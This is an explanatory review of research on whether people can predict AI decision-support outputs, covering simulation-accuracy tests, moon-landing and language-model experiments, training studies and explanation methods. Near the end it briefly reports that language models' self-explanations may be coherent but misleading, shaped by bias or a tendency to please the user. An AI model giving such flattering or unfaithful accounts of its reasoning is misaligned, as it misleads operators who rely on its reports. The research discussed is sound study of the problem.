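# Can human operators anticipate what AI decision-support systems will output?

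## What does it mean to anticipate an AI system's output?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The output may be a label on a radar track, a forecast, a warning or a summary of several hundred reports. The operator is whoever uses the output to decide or to advise someone else who decides, so an intelligence analyst is also an operator. The system and operator together form a human-machine team, and their joint decision is the one that results after the operator accepts, changes or rejects the output. Researchers have studied for decades how automation surprises the people who work with it. With AI, the concern is broader and includes whether operators can foresee what a system will output, where it will fail, and what they and the system will decide together.

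The US military's Maven Smart System is a large current example. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as an AI-enabled battlefield management system and reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. A month earlier, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cited a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users. Newer tools go further towards recommending action. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that would list target options so quickly that a staff would have little chance to form its own idea of what the list should contain.

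In intelligence, a typical use is strategic warning, the attempt to spot a war or a coup before it happens. SCSP and CETaS's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint report by an American policy group and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, examines how well current AI can assess geopolitical events. An analyst might ask such a system how likely a government is to close its border within a month, then decide whether to include the figure in a warning to a minister. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says in *AI and expertise* that decision-makers who use intelligence are already delegating their "senses and sense-making". An analyst who relies on an AI system delegates a second time, and the minister can foresee the system's mistakes only through the analyst.

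Anticipation is an operator's ability to say what a system will output, or whether the output will be right, before seeing it. A system's predictability is how well a given person with given information can anticipate its outputs. The definition includes the person and the information because an engineer with the test logs may anticipate many outputs that a watch officer with a screen cannot.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) give a widely used definition in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. They call a system predictable to the extent that people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether its outputs are correct or incorrect. An outcome is predictable in this sense if someone could have foreseen it when the system went into use, regardless of whether it follows logically from the way the system works. They argue that nobody can account for every source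 of error across design, development and deployment, and that even a system with no detectable design error may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a hypothetical program that ranks harbours by undeclared cargo might put an allied naval base at the top because navies declare nothing. The ranking would follow the program's rule but be useless to a customs officer.

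Taddeo and colleagues focus on the moment of deployment. An operator tries to anticipate outputs later, with a particular case on the screen. After some weeks of use, she may foresee outputs that nobody foresaw on the first day, but she may lose that skill when the supplier changes the software.

### Two systems in a strait

How well an operator can anticipate a system's output can differ greatly from how accurate the system is, as a hypothetical example shows. Two systems label vessels as fishing boats or cargo ships, and a watch officer uses the labels to decide where to send her one patrol boat. She tries both systems on the same 100 vessels, half of each kind. For each vessel, she looks at the track and writes down the label she expects each system to give before she sees it.

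System A is a trained model that combines radar, images and past routes. It labels 90 vessels correctly, but the officer foresees only 65 of its labels, and tossing a coin would have matched about 50. System B's only rule is that anything slower than eight knots is a fishing boat. It labels 75 vessels correctly. The officer foresees 95 of its labels, missing only a few for vessels travelling at close to eight knots.

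With System B, she can plan for particular mistakes. It will label fishing boats running home at ten knots as cargo ships, and cargo ships slowing down for the harbour pilot as fishing boats. Suppose 40 of the vessels are in those two situations and all 25 errors fall among them. If she checks those 40 by radio, she ends up with 100 correct labels.

With System A, she can plan only for how many labels will be wrong, about ten in the next hundred. She sees no pattern in the errors, so she would have to check every vessel to be sure of catching them all. Her surprise is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. The system surprised her 35 times but was wrong only ten times, so at least 25 of the surprising labels were correct. If she overruled it whenever it surprised her, the team would finish with at most 75 correct labels, no better than System B alone.

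The officer's ability to anticipate System B's output helps her only if she can act on it, so System B is not necessarily the better purchase. If she has no time to radio anyone, she gets 90 correct labels from System A and 75 from System B.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme on the subject, uses a similar example of six imagined self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, while two show no pattern that a simple formula would capture. The paper argues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is preferable. In the strait example, however, the systems also differ in accuracy, and buyers will often face the same harder choice between a system that is right more often and one whose errors people can anticipate.

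### Accuracy, reliability, explanation and trust

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and a system can be accurate even if nobody can anticipate its outputs. Reliability is a looser term. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, safety when failures occur, and predictability. Predictability in that paper means whether the system can "recognize when it is likely to fail". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats predictability as calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual success. A calibrated system is right on about 80 of every 100 outputs it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration may well help an operator who sees the confidence figure, but testing for it doesn't require any operator to predict anything.

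Consistency does not guarantee that users can anticipate a system's output either. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, always returns the same string for the same file, but no user could say beforehand what the string will be.

An explanation is information about why a system gave, or gives, a certain output. It can help people anticipate outputs, but explanation and anticipation are separate. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, point out that a person could predict an AI's performance from its past accuracy alone, without knowing how it reaches a result. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, similarly distinguishes the demand that a system do what people expect of it from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. *Predictable Artificial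 Intelligence* considers whether anyone could have known beforehand that a delivery robot would fail to bring a parcel, and leaves the account of what went wrong to research on explanation.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also distinguishes explainability from display transparency. Explainability means explaining afterwards the reasoning behind an output, while display transparency is how far the interface shows, in real time, the system's current state, its reasons and its expected next step. Both inform the operator's mental model, her working understanding of what the system does and where it fails.

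Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system without being able to anticipate its output. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not it is right. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations risked causing over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it. An operator with a strong automation bias may score high on a trust questionnaire and follow every recommendation, yet be unable to name one situation in which the system fails.

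An experimenter therefore has to measure anticipation by asking people to guess what the system will output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output, then guesses what the system will output for a changed version of that input. Simulation accuracy is the share of guesses that match the system's output. The officer in the strait took a forward simulation test and scored 65% on System A.

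### Four things an operator might foresee

Suppose the analyst with the border question is about to run the warning system. She might foresee its exact output, say a probability of 62%, but more plausibly she foresees a range, such as "somewhere above a half". The system's design sets the outer limits of that range. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that an AI system's unpredictability always has limits, because hardware and software determine which actions it can take. They write about weapons, but the point also applies to decision-support systems. A two-label classifier can surprise its operator in only one way per case, whereas a system that writes free text can do so in very many. Blanchard and colleagues also treat predictability as a spectrum and expect no real military system to sit at either end.

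A person can anticipate an AI system's output without being able to anticipate whether it will be correct. For example, a newcomer who knows System B's speed rule but nothing about the habits of fishing boats would predict nearly every label but would not know which ones were wrong. Kandul and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate an AI's success by asking them to guess whether it would land a simulated spacecraft, but did not ask which manoeuvre it would choose.

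Finally, someone might anticipate the decision that a human and the system produce together, which takes more than predicting the system's output. Two analysts can receive the same 62% and send the minister different warnings, one because she distrusts the system on this region, the other because leaving out a figure has caused him trouble before. For similar reasons, Taddeo and colleagues recommend that governance focus on human-machine teams rather than on AI systems alone.

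### Would a fully predictable system be useless?

The main objection to all this is that people consult a system to learn something, and they would learn nothing new from a system whose every output they foresaw. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* grants that original, unpredictable outputs are one of the motives for using AI. Information theory makes the objection exact. An output to which the operator gives probability *p* beforehand carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, which is one bit if she thought it as likely as not and zero if she was certain of it.

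That formula measures what the officer learns about the label, but she wants to learn about the vessel. System A would still be right on 90 of the 100 vessels if it correctly labelled all 80 that pass by day and got half of the 20 that pass at night wrong. The officer might still foresee only 65 of the labels, but if she knew about the night-time failures, she could accept the daytime labels and check 20 vessels instead of 100.

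The gain can also be measured in bits, assuming that errors fall equally on both kinds of vessel. For an officer who knows only the 90% figure, each label gives 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits, of information about the vessel, where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1−*q*) log₂(1−*q*) measures the remaining uncertainty. For an officer who also knows about the night-time errors, a daytime label gives a full bit and a night-time label gives none, for an average of 0.8 bits. Knowing when the system is right makes its labels more informative to her, even though they surprise her as often as before.

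So the objection applies only to foresight of the exact output, and only under strict conditions. The operator would have to foresee the output in every case, from information she already had, and with no more effort than it takes to run the system. System B does not meet these conditions, because the officer can name its labels only after somebody has measured the speeds, and comparing a hundred speeds with the number eight all night would take her more effort than running the system. A system would also be redundant if a commander could name the joint decision in every case before the system ran, because the output would then make no difference. Knowing how the team will respond to each possible output does not make the system redundant, and the commander needs that knowledge to plan.

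The operator most needs to foresee whether the system will be right. Knowing the range of likely outputs also helps her prepare, for instance by drafting orders for either label. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a client who uses a language model to write a marketing speech. The client wants to be surprised by the wording, but needs to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and persuade its audience.

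This answer is weakest when a system detects what the operator cannot, because she gains most from it then but is least able to tell a discovery from a fault. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes training a second model to forecast where the first will succeed, so that nobody has to redo the original task. Such a forecaster needs a record of similar cases. One can collect thousands of cases for ship labels, but the record for the outbreak of wars is short, and SCSP and CETaS put data scarcity first among the challenges they list.

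### From surprised pilots to mutual predictability

Blanchard and colleagues recall that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel debated in print whether people could predict what machines would do. Much of the evidence on whether working operators can do so came later, from airliners.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots kept asking "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They describe an automation surprise as starting when a pilot makes a wrong entry, or when the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors, and the crew's understanding of the automation becomes out of date. Crews generally notice the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather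 than from the displays, when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, little time may remain to recover.

Woods and Sarter found that the risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediate instruction, the crew had gaps in its mental model, and feedback about present and future behaviour was weak. Designers often replied that the equipment had "performed as designed". Taddeo and colleagues later described the same problem of outcomes that are formally correct but that nobody wanted.

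Because these findings are based on surprises reported after the fact, they show that pilots sometimes failed to predict the automation, but not how often they would have predicted it correctly if asked in advance. An autopilot also acts on its own, whereas a decision-support system waits for its operator, who usually has a chance to stop a bad output before it does harm. Gaps in the operator's mental model and weak feedback are still problems in decision support, and the chance to intervene doesn't reduce them.

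The remedy that grew out of this work was to treat automation as a team member. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that systems must be designed from the start so that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can redirect it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, made mutual predictability one of four requirements for any joint activity, along with an agreement to work together, the ability to direct one another, and common ground. They reasoned that people in closely linked work can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do.

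Human teammates learn to anticipate one another through long experience together, and organisations with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures instead. People also guess at a colleague's thinking from their own, but Klein and colleagues thought this would usually mislead them about a machine. Their essay states principles and reports no test of how well operators predict anything. Another National Academies report has since repeated its demand for predictability almost word for word, among the requirements for team-like work between people and automation. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) urges armies to look beyond the model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" within the human-machine team.

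Klein and colleagues also noted that making automation more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that operators may then hesitate to adapt their own habits to it. This difficulty has grown since. The National Academies' 2022 report expects the same problem with systems that keep learning in use, because their capabilities and the kinds of decisions they produce will change, making it increasingly hard to keep operators' mental models accurate through training.

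## How well do people predict what AI systems will do?

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim outlined the two tests of anticipation, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) turned them into a controlled procedure that later studies have drawn on.

The watch officer in the strait took a forward simulation test, which shows whether she can predict the system's output for a new case. A counterfactual simulation test shows whether she knows which features of a case determine the output. For example, she might be told that System B labelled a vessel travelling at seven knots a "fishing boat", and be asked how it would label the same vessel at nine knots.

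Both tests produce the same kind of score. If xᵢ is the input in test case *i*, f(xᵢ) is the system's output and gᵢ is the person's guess, then over *n* cases

simulation accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the guess matches the output and 0 when it doesn't. In counterfactual simulation, xᵢ is the changed input. If the system outputs a probability, exact matches will be rare, so the experimenter has to decide how close a guess must be to count as a match. In some studies, participants predict only whether the system will be right, and the same formula can be used with "right" or "wrong" in place of the output.

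### What would a naive guess have scored?

Someone who correctly predicts 90% of a system's outputs may be very good at anticipating what it will do, or may have no ability to anticipate it at all. For example, if a system raises an alarm for two ships in every hundred, someone who always guesses "no alarm" will be right 98% of the time without predicting a single alarm.

Another shortcut is predicting that the system will be right. System A labels 90 of the 100 vessels correctly, so an officer who could identify every vessel herself would score 90% by using her own labels as predictions, even if she knew nothing about the system. She would miss all ten of its errors, which are the cases she most needs to foresee. In a counterfactual test, people can score well by guessing that the output will stay the same if most of the changes are too small to alter it.

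A score therefore means little without the score a naive guess would get on the same cases. If *S* is a person's simulation accuracy and *B* is the naive score, then (*S* − *B*)/(1 − *B*) is how much her knowledge improved on the naive guess, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Against a coin toss, the officer's 65% on System A gives 0.3 and her 95% on System B gives 0.9. A negative value means she did worse than the naive guess.

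### Four controls

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to block these shortcuts. They tested whether explanations help people predict what a system will do, and found no clear benefit for most of the methods they tried. Their four controls are useful for much more than testing explanations.

They first separated the cases they explained from the cases they used to test people, because an explanation often reveals the output. One popular method lists the words that counted towards rating a film review "positive", along with a predicted probability. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases they explained, so participants could read the answer from the explanation.

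The second control was a baseline without explanations. Participants studied 16 examples with the system's outputs and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. The first round was needed to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the examples. The separation is imperfect, because seeing the examples a second time might improve predictions on its own.

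Third, Hase and Bansal balanced the test cases. The system was right in half of them and wrong in the other half, and each of its two outputs came up equally often. Anyone who always predicted the correct answer, or always predicted the same output, would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes to the input altered the output, so repeating the original output would also score 50%.

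Finally, they required participants to guess on every case. If people could skip cases, they would answer only when they felt sure, and an explanation method that works very well for only a few cases would look better than it is.

Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two simple classifiers. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanation, the students scored about 70% in forward simulation (with a margin of error of roughly six points) and 63% in counterfactual simulation (roughly eight points). Any naive guessing strategy would have scored 50%, so after 16 examples the students could predict the classifiers' outputs to some extent.

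An operator's score on a balanced test can differ from her accuracy at work, because failures make up half of the test and usually far less of her working day. A hypothetical operator who correctly predicts the system's output in 60% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong would score 70% on a balanced test. At work, with a system that is right 90% of the time, she would score 62%, below the 90% she could get by always predicting that the system would give the correct answer. A balanced test is useful for measuring whether someone can tell likely failures from likely successes, but it doesn't measure how often the system will surprise her.

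### Will the spacecraft land?

Kandul and colleagues compared how well people predict an AI with how well they predict a person doing the same job. In June 2022, they had 119 students in a Zurich laboratory play a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. Each student first played 30 rounds, then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human pilot. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. A correct guess could earn eight Swiss francs. The students got no feedback between landings, and at the end they estimated how many they had guessed correctly.

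The researchers matched the AI and the human pilot on success rate, so a difference in accuracy could not explain a difference in predictability. But the two flew very differently. People tend to steady the craft above the middle of the screen and then lower it between the flags, while the AI had learned to touch down outside the landing area and slide along the ground into it.

The students were about nine percentage points worse at predicting the AI than at predicting the human pilot. Half of them knew which of the two was flying, but this made no difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's unfamiliar way of flying. The published results give separate scores for successful and failed landings. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time, which implies that 60% of the landings succeeded. The last column of the table is calculated from those figures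 and does not appear in the paper.

| Who was flying | Successful landings guessed correctly | Failed landings guessed correctly | All landings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, students knew | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| AI, students did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Human, students knew | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Human, students did not know | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| Always guessing "success" | 100% | 0% | 60% |

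Kandul and colleagues find that the students predicted better than chance in all four conditions. The students also did better than they would have by always guessing success when a human was flying, but not when the AI was.

The students had still noticed something about the AI. With successes and failures weighted equally, they scored about 58%, while always guessing "success" would score 50%. But predicting a crash raises the total share of correct predictions only if the prediction is right more than half the time, and their predictions about the AI fell short of that. By the same calculation, when a student predicted that the AI would crash, it did so about 48% of the time, compared with 40% of landings overall. Predictions that the human pilot would crash were right 56 to 59% of the time.

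A weak warning may still be useful, because if a crash would do much more harm than an unnecessary check, an operator should check even when a failure is less likely than not. But she would need to know how weak her warnings are. The students' average estimate of their own score on the AI was close to the truth, but they thought they had predicted the AI and the human equally well, when their actual scores differed.

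Skill at the game didn't help either. Most students never managed a landing, and the average success rate was 10.5%. Those who landed more often were no better at predicting the AI or the human pilot, but they estimated their accuracy about two percentage points higher for every ten-point increase in landing success. This bears on the common assumption that an expert in a task can supervise a machine that performs it, because a good pilot knows how human pilots fail and this AI failed differently.

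The experiment tested whether students could predict success in one game, and gave them no chance to learn from their mistakes. Kandul and colleagues cite other work in which people were good at predicting an image classifier but bad at predicting a program that played a real-time strategy game. Their own result shows that an AI can be as accurate as a person and still be harder to predict, but not how large the gap would be for a system that labels ships.

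### What does one answer from a language model suggest about the next?

The moon-landing AI had only one task, and the students saw it perform that task 20 times. A language model will answer questions on almost any subject, so its users see only a tiny sample of what it can do and have to generalise from those answers to new questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants did not have to predict the answer itself. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and gave a new estimate for the first question. The researchers gathered 18,972 such pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

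For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a correct answer about a television comedy did not change what they expected on an arithmetic question. When they did change their estimate, they followed patterns regular enough for a computer to learn. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT assigned the higher probability to the one that did about 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

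A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one, and a person who answers a question correctly can usually answer a similar one. These assumptions can fail for a language model. People who saw Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of which footballer was playing where in one question but lost track in another with almost the same wording.

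Vafa and colleagues show why this could make a more capable model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a more capable one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and gets no errors. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she then divides her questions equally among the three subjects, the model will get a third of them wrong.

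To test for this effect, they scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' results. A correct answer earns *b* points, where *b* is the probability a person gave to the model answering correctly. A wrong answer earns α(1 − *b*), where α sets how much a wrong answer matters. A user with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). For a user who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

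That reversal is the paper's best-known result, but the scores behind it are close together. Vafa and colleagues estimated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's imitation of the participants' beliefs. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one, so the score is close to the average probability that people gave to the model being wrong on questions it would get wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that people gave the model a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This held for all eight models, large and small.

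Even a professional who tests a model carefully may generalise too far. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined models that estimate probabilities without having seen examples of the task. Their performance varied greatly between tasks drawn from the same dataset, and broad subject expertise did not explain the variation. The study tested models, not their users, but its finding applies to the analyst with the border question. If her system has forecast border closures well, she has little reason to expect it to do as well on cabinet resignations in the same country, and would have to check its record on those separately.

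### Do the errors fall where people expect them?

Most people would expect an AI system to fail on hard questions and get easy ones right, in which case operators could anticipate its errors from their own sense of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The researchers surveyed people on how likely an average person was to fail at such items, and used the answers to rate every item's difficulty from 0 to 100.

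As commonly expected, the models did worse on items that people judged harder, so human judgements of difficulty were a useful rough guide. But contrary to expectation, the models were unreliable at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% correct even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers, reasonably trusts it to add 3,913 and 92, and gets a wrong answer.

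The newer models in the study also gave fewer signs that they couldn't answer a question correctly. Early models often responded without answering the question, which at least warned the user. In later models, plausible wrong answers largely replaced these non-answers, and refusals did not become reliably more common as questions got harder.

A second survey asked people to judge the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive. This measured whether they could spot an error after seeing it, which is a different skill from anticipating one. They often accepted wrong answers. This mistake was rare enough to make supervision safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to check. The participants were mostly not experts, so a chemist might have caught more of the chemistry errors.

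The models in that study are old, and none used the longer reasoning of later systems. In an online document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These examples are anecdotes, so they show that the faults persisted but not how common they were.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives a reason to think that the shortcomings of early models do not fully explain the mismatch. It describes linear probes, which are simple statistical tests applied to a model's internal activity after it receives a question and before it writes a word. In mathematics and programming, the probes could predict whether the model would succeed. The measure of difficulty they recovered was specific to each model, differed systematically from human judgements, and changed with the settings used to generate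 the answer. An operator who assumes that the system will struggle with the same questions they would is therefore using the wrong measure of difficulty.

A probe could make the forecast that the operator can't, but she would then depend on a second system. The paper identifies cases in which the probe's reliability becomes the limiting factor. Asking the model is easier but gives a biased answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. An operator could use such estimates to decide which outputs to check first, but not as accurate probabilities of success.

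These studies all concern success and failure, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict the answer itself. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed the model's answer to a changed version of it. The researchers told them to set aside their own answers. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation from the model and 63.4% of the time with one.

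Accuracy varied widely with the type of change. When the change only weakened or strengthened a word, such as "all" to "some", people guessed 82% of the answers correctly. Many of them simply assumed that the model would answer as before, which is one of the naive guesses a good test has to guard against. When the new question reversed something the original took for granted, they got 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The volunteers evidently expected GPT-4 to react to a changed premise in a particular way, and they were usually wrong. This is worrying for analysts, because "what would the system output if the ceasefire had not held?" is a question of this type.

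### Does practice help?

Most people in these experiments were new to the systems they were predicting, whereas an operator may use the same system for months and her employer can train her. Three lines of research have tried to give people a better mental model of a system quickly, by describing how it errs, showing them the information it uses, or teaching them the kinds of cases where it fails.

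In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) tested the effect of describing AI agents' errors to the people they advised. Their 80 online participants had to place food supplies and a generator in a storm-struck city, with a separate AI agent advising on each. Each agent also provided a map summarising flood and no-go areas. The two maps always matched for half of the participants but could conflict for the other half, because one agent or the other had drawn its map wrongly in six of the twelve tasks. Within each half, the experimenters told some participants about the agents' errors and how these affected the maps, and told the others nothing.

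When the agents conflicted, the participants who knew nothing about the errors made better decisions on average. They looked at more of the information and took longer, apparently because the contradictory maps had made them cautious. The informed participants worked faster, reported less effort and agreed with the agents more often, but they were no better at choosing when to agree. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing gave them an "illusion of understanding" that wore off with experience.

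The informed group improved significantly over the twelve tasks, and the uninformed group did not. This is only weak evidence for the briefing, because the informed group gained about 1.0 point per task and the other about 0.6, each with a margin of 0.4, so the two rates could easily be the same. When the agents' maps matched, the briefing made no difference to decision quality. Any errors in those maps were shared, so participants had no correct version to turn to. The experiment measured decisions, workload and agreement, and participants did not have to predict what an agent would suggest. The results are still a useful warning that an accurate description of a system's faults can make people less careful at first, before they become more capable.

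In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) used data from 180 participants who commanded a simulated Mars landing and had to decide whether to go ahead or abort. An AI adviser was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Some participants saw only charts of the planned flight and the AI's recommendation. Others also saw the position, weather and entry-angle data behind it, a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, or both.

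Participants with only the charts made the correct final decision about 70% of the time, and those with any of the additions did so about 80% of the time. All groups did better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. If the weather fully determined when the AI failed, a participant who had worked out the rule could have been right every time by reversing its advice in bad weather. Yet participants with the extra help still agreed with roughly 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

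People who saw the background data made similar decisions to those who saw the explanations, but they were less inclined to defer to the AI and better at identifying the conditions in which it erred. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, an earlier study of the same design, also reports that participants could tell when to trust the recommendations. This comes close to anticipating whether the system will be right, although Srivastava and Feigh did not ask for a forecast of each recommendation. They also took the results for two of their four groups from earlier experiments, so differences between the participants may account for part of the gain.

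Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of training in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. People without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

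The lessons improved forecasts on some topics and worsened them on others. The share of correct forecasts rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think the declines occurred because participants applied a description to questions it didn't fit. No comparison group answered twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, because many online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. The other experiments that recruited online should therefore be read with some caution, although they did screen people for comprehension.

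Better anticipation did not always lead to better decisions. Stringham and colleagues were following up a 2023 experiment by Hussein Mozannar and others, which taught people similar descriptions and measured the combined accuracy of person and system. The teaching improved that accuracy when the system classified images, but not when GPT-3.5 answered the same kind of questions. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. The officer in the strait would have the same problem if she knew which labels to doubt but had no time to radio the ships.

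How much training can help also depends on how the errors are distributed. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a type of case is worth teaching. Its coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within it, and its error ratio is the number of wrong outputs within it divided by the number of right ones. If System A makes all ten of its errors among the 20 vessels that pass at night, "night" has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 1, so the officer needs to learn only one short rule.

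Few rules for predicting language models' errors are as good as that. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got a third or more of the problems wrong. They excluded one skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was zero. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned to expect errors on that skill would have a warning for about one error in nine. The other errors were spread across skills at which the model usually succeeded, so the best guess for any single problem requiring those skills was that the model would get it right.

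## Do explanations help people predict the next output?

An operator who cannot learn a short rule for a system's errors might still predict its next output better after seeing explanations of earlier ones. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict outputs with and without explanations. Experiments on older systems mostly found little or no improvement. Recent tests on language models have had better results, but most of them used another model instead of people to make the predictions.

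### Four explanations of one film review

The film-review classifier in Hase and Bansal's experiment rated this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Hase and Bansal published the explanations that several methods produced for that output.

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") gives each word a weight. It makes many altered copies of the review by leaving out words, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple sum to the results:

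probability of "positive" ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅

Here zⱼ is 1 if the copy contains word *j* and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is the amount that word adds or subtracts, and w₀ is a baseline. The sum approximates the classifier only for texts close to the original, which is why the method is called local. Hase and Bansal limited the sum to five words. For the bittersweet film, the baseline was 0.91 and every word's weight was smaller than 0.04.

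A second method, Anchor, also runs the classifier on altered copies of the review, but it searches for a rule, meaning a condition under which the output almost always stays the same. For this review, the rule was that if the word "bittersweet" is present, the classifier will very probably output "positive".

An explanation can also point to a similar past case. Hase and Bansal built a separate classifier, which they call a prototype model, to do this. It turns each review into a point in an abstract space and stores 40 reference points, or prototypes, for each label. A new review gets the label of the prototype it most resembles, where similarity is e^(−d²) and *d* is the distance between the two points. The explanation is the closest prototype, in this case a review praising a first-time director for working around the sappier parts of his screenplay. The classifier uses this comparison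 to produce its output, whereas LIME's sum only approximates a classifier from outside.

A language model can explain its own answers in writing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes these free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. A model that rated the same review might explain that "rich with human events" outweighs the sadness in "bittersweet". This is easier to read than a list of weights, but nobody has removed those words and rerun the model to see whether the rating changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of bias or a tendency to please the user.

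### Why the next output can still be a surprise

Hase and Bansal then changed three words so that the sentence read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The classifier's output switched to negative, which was hard to predict from the explanations of the first output.

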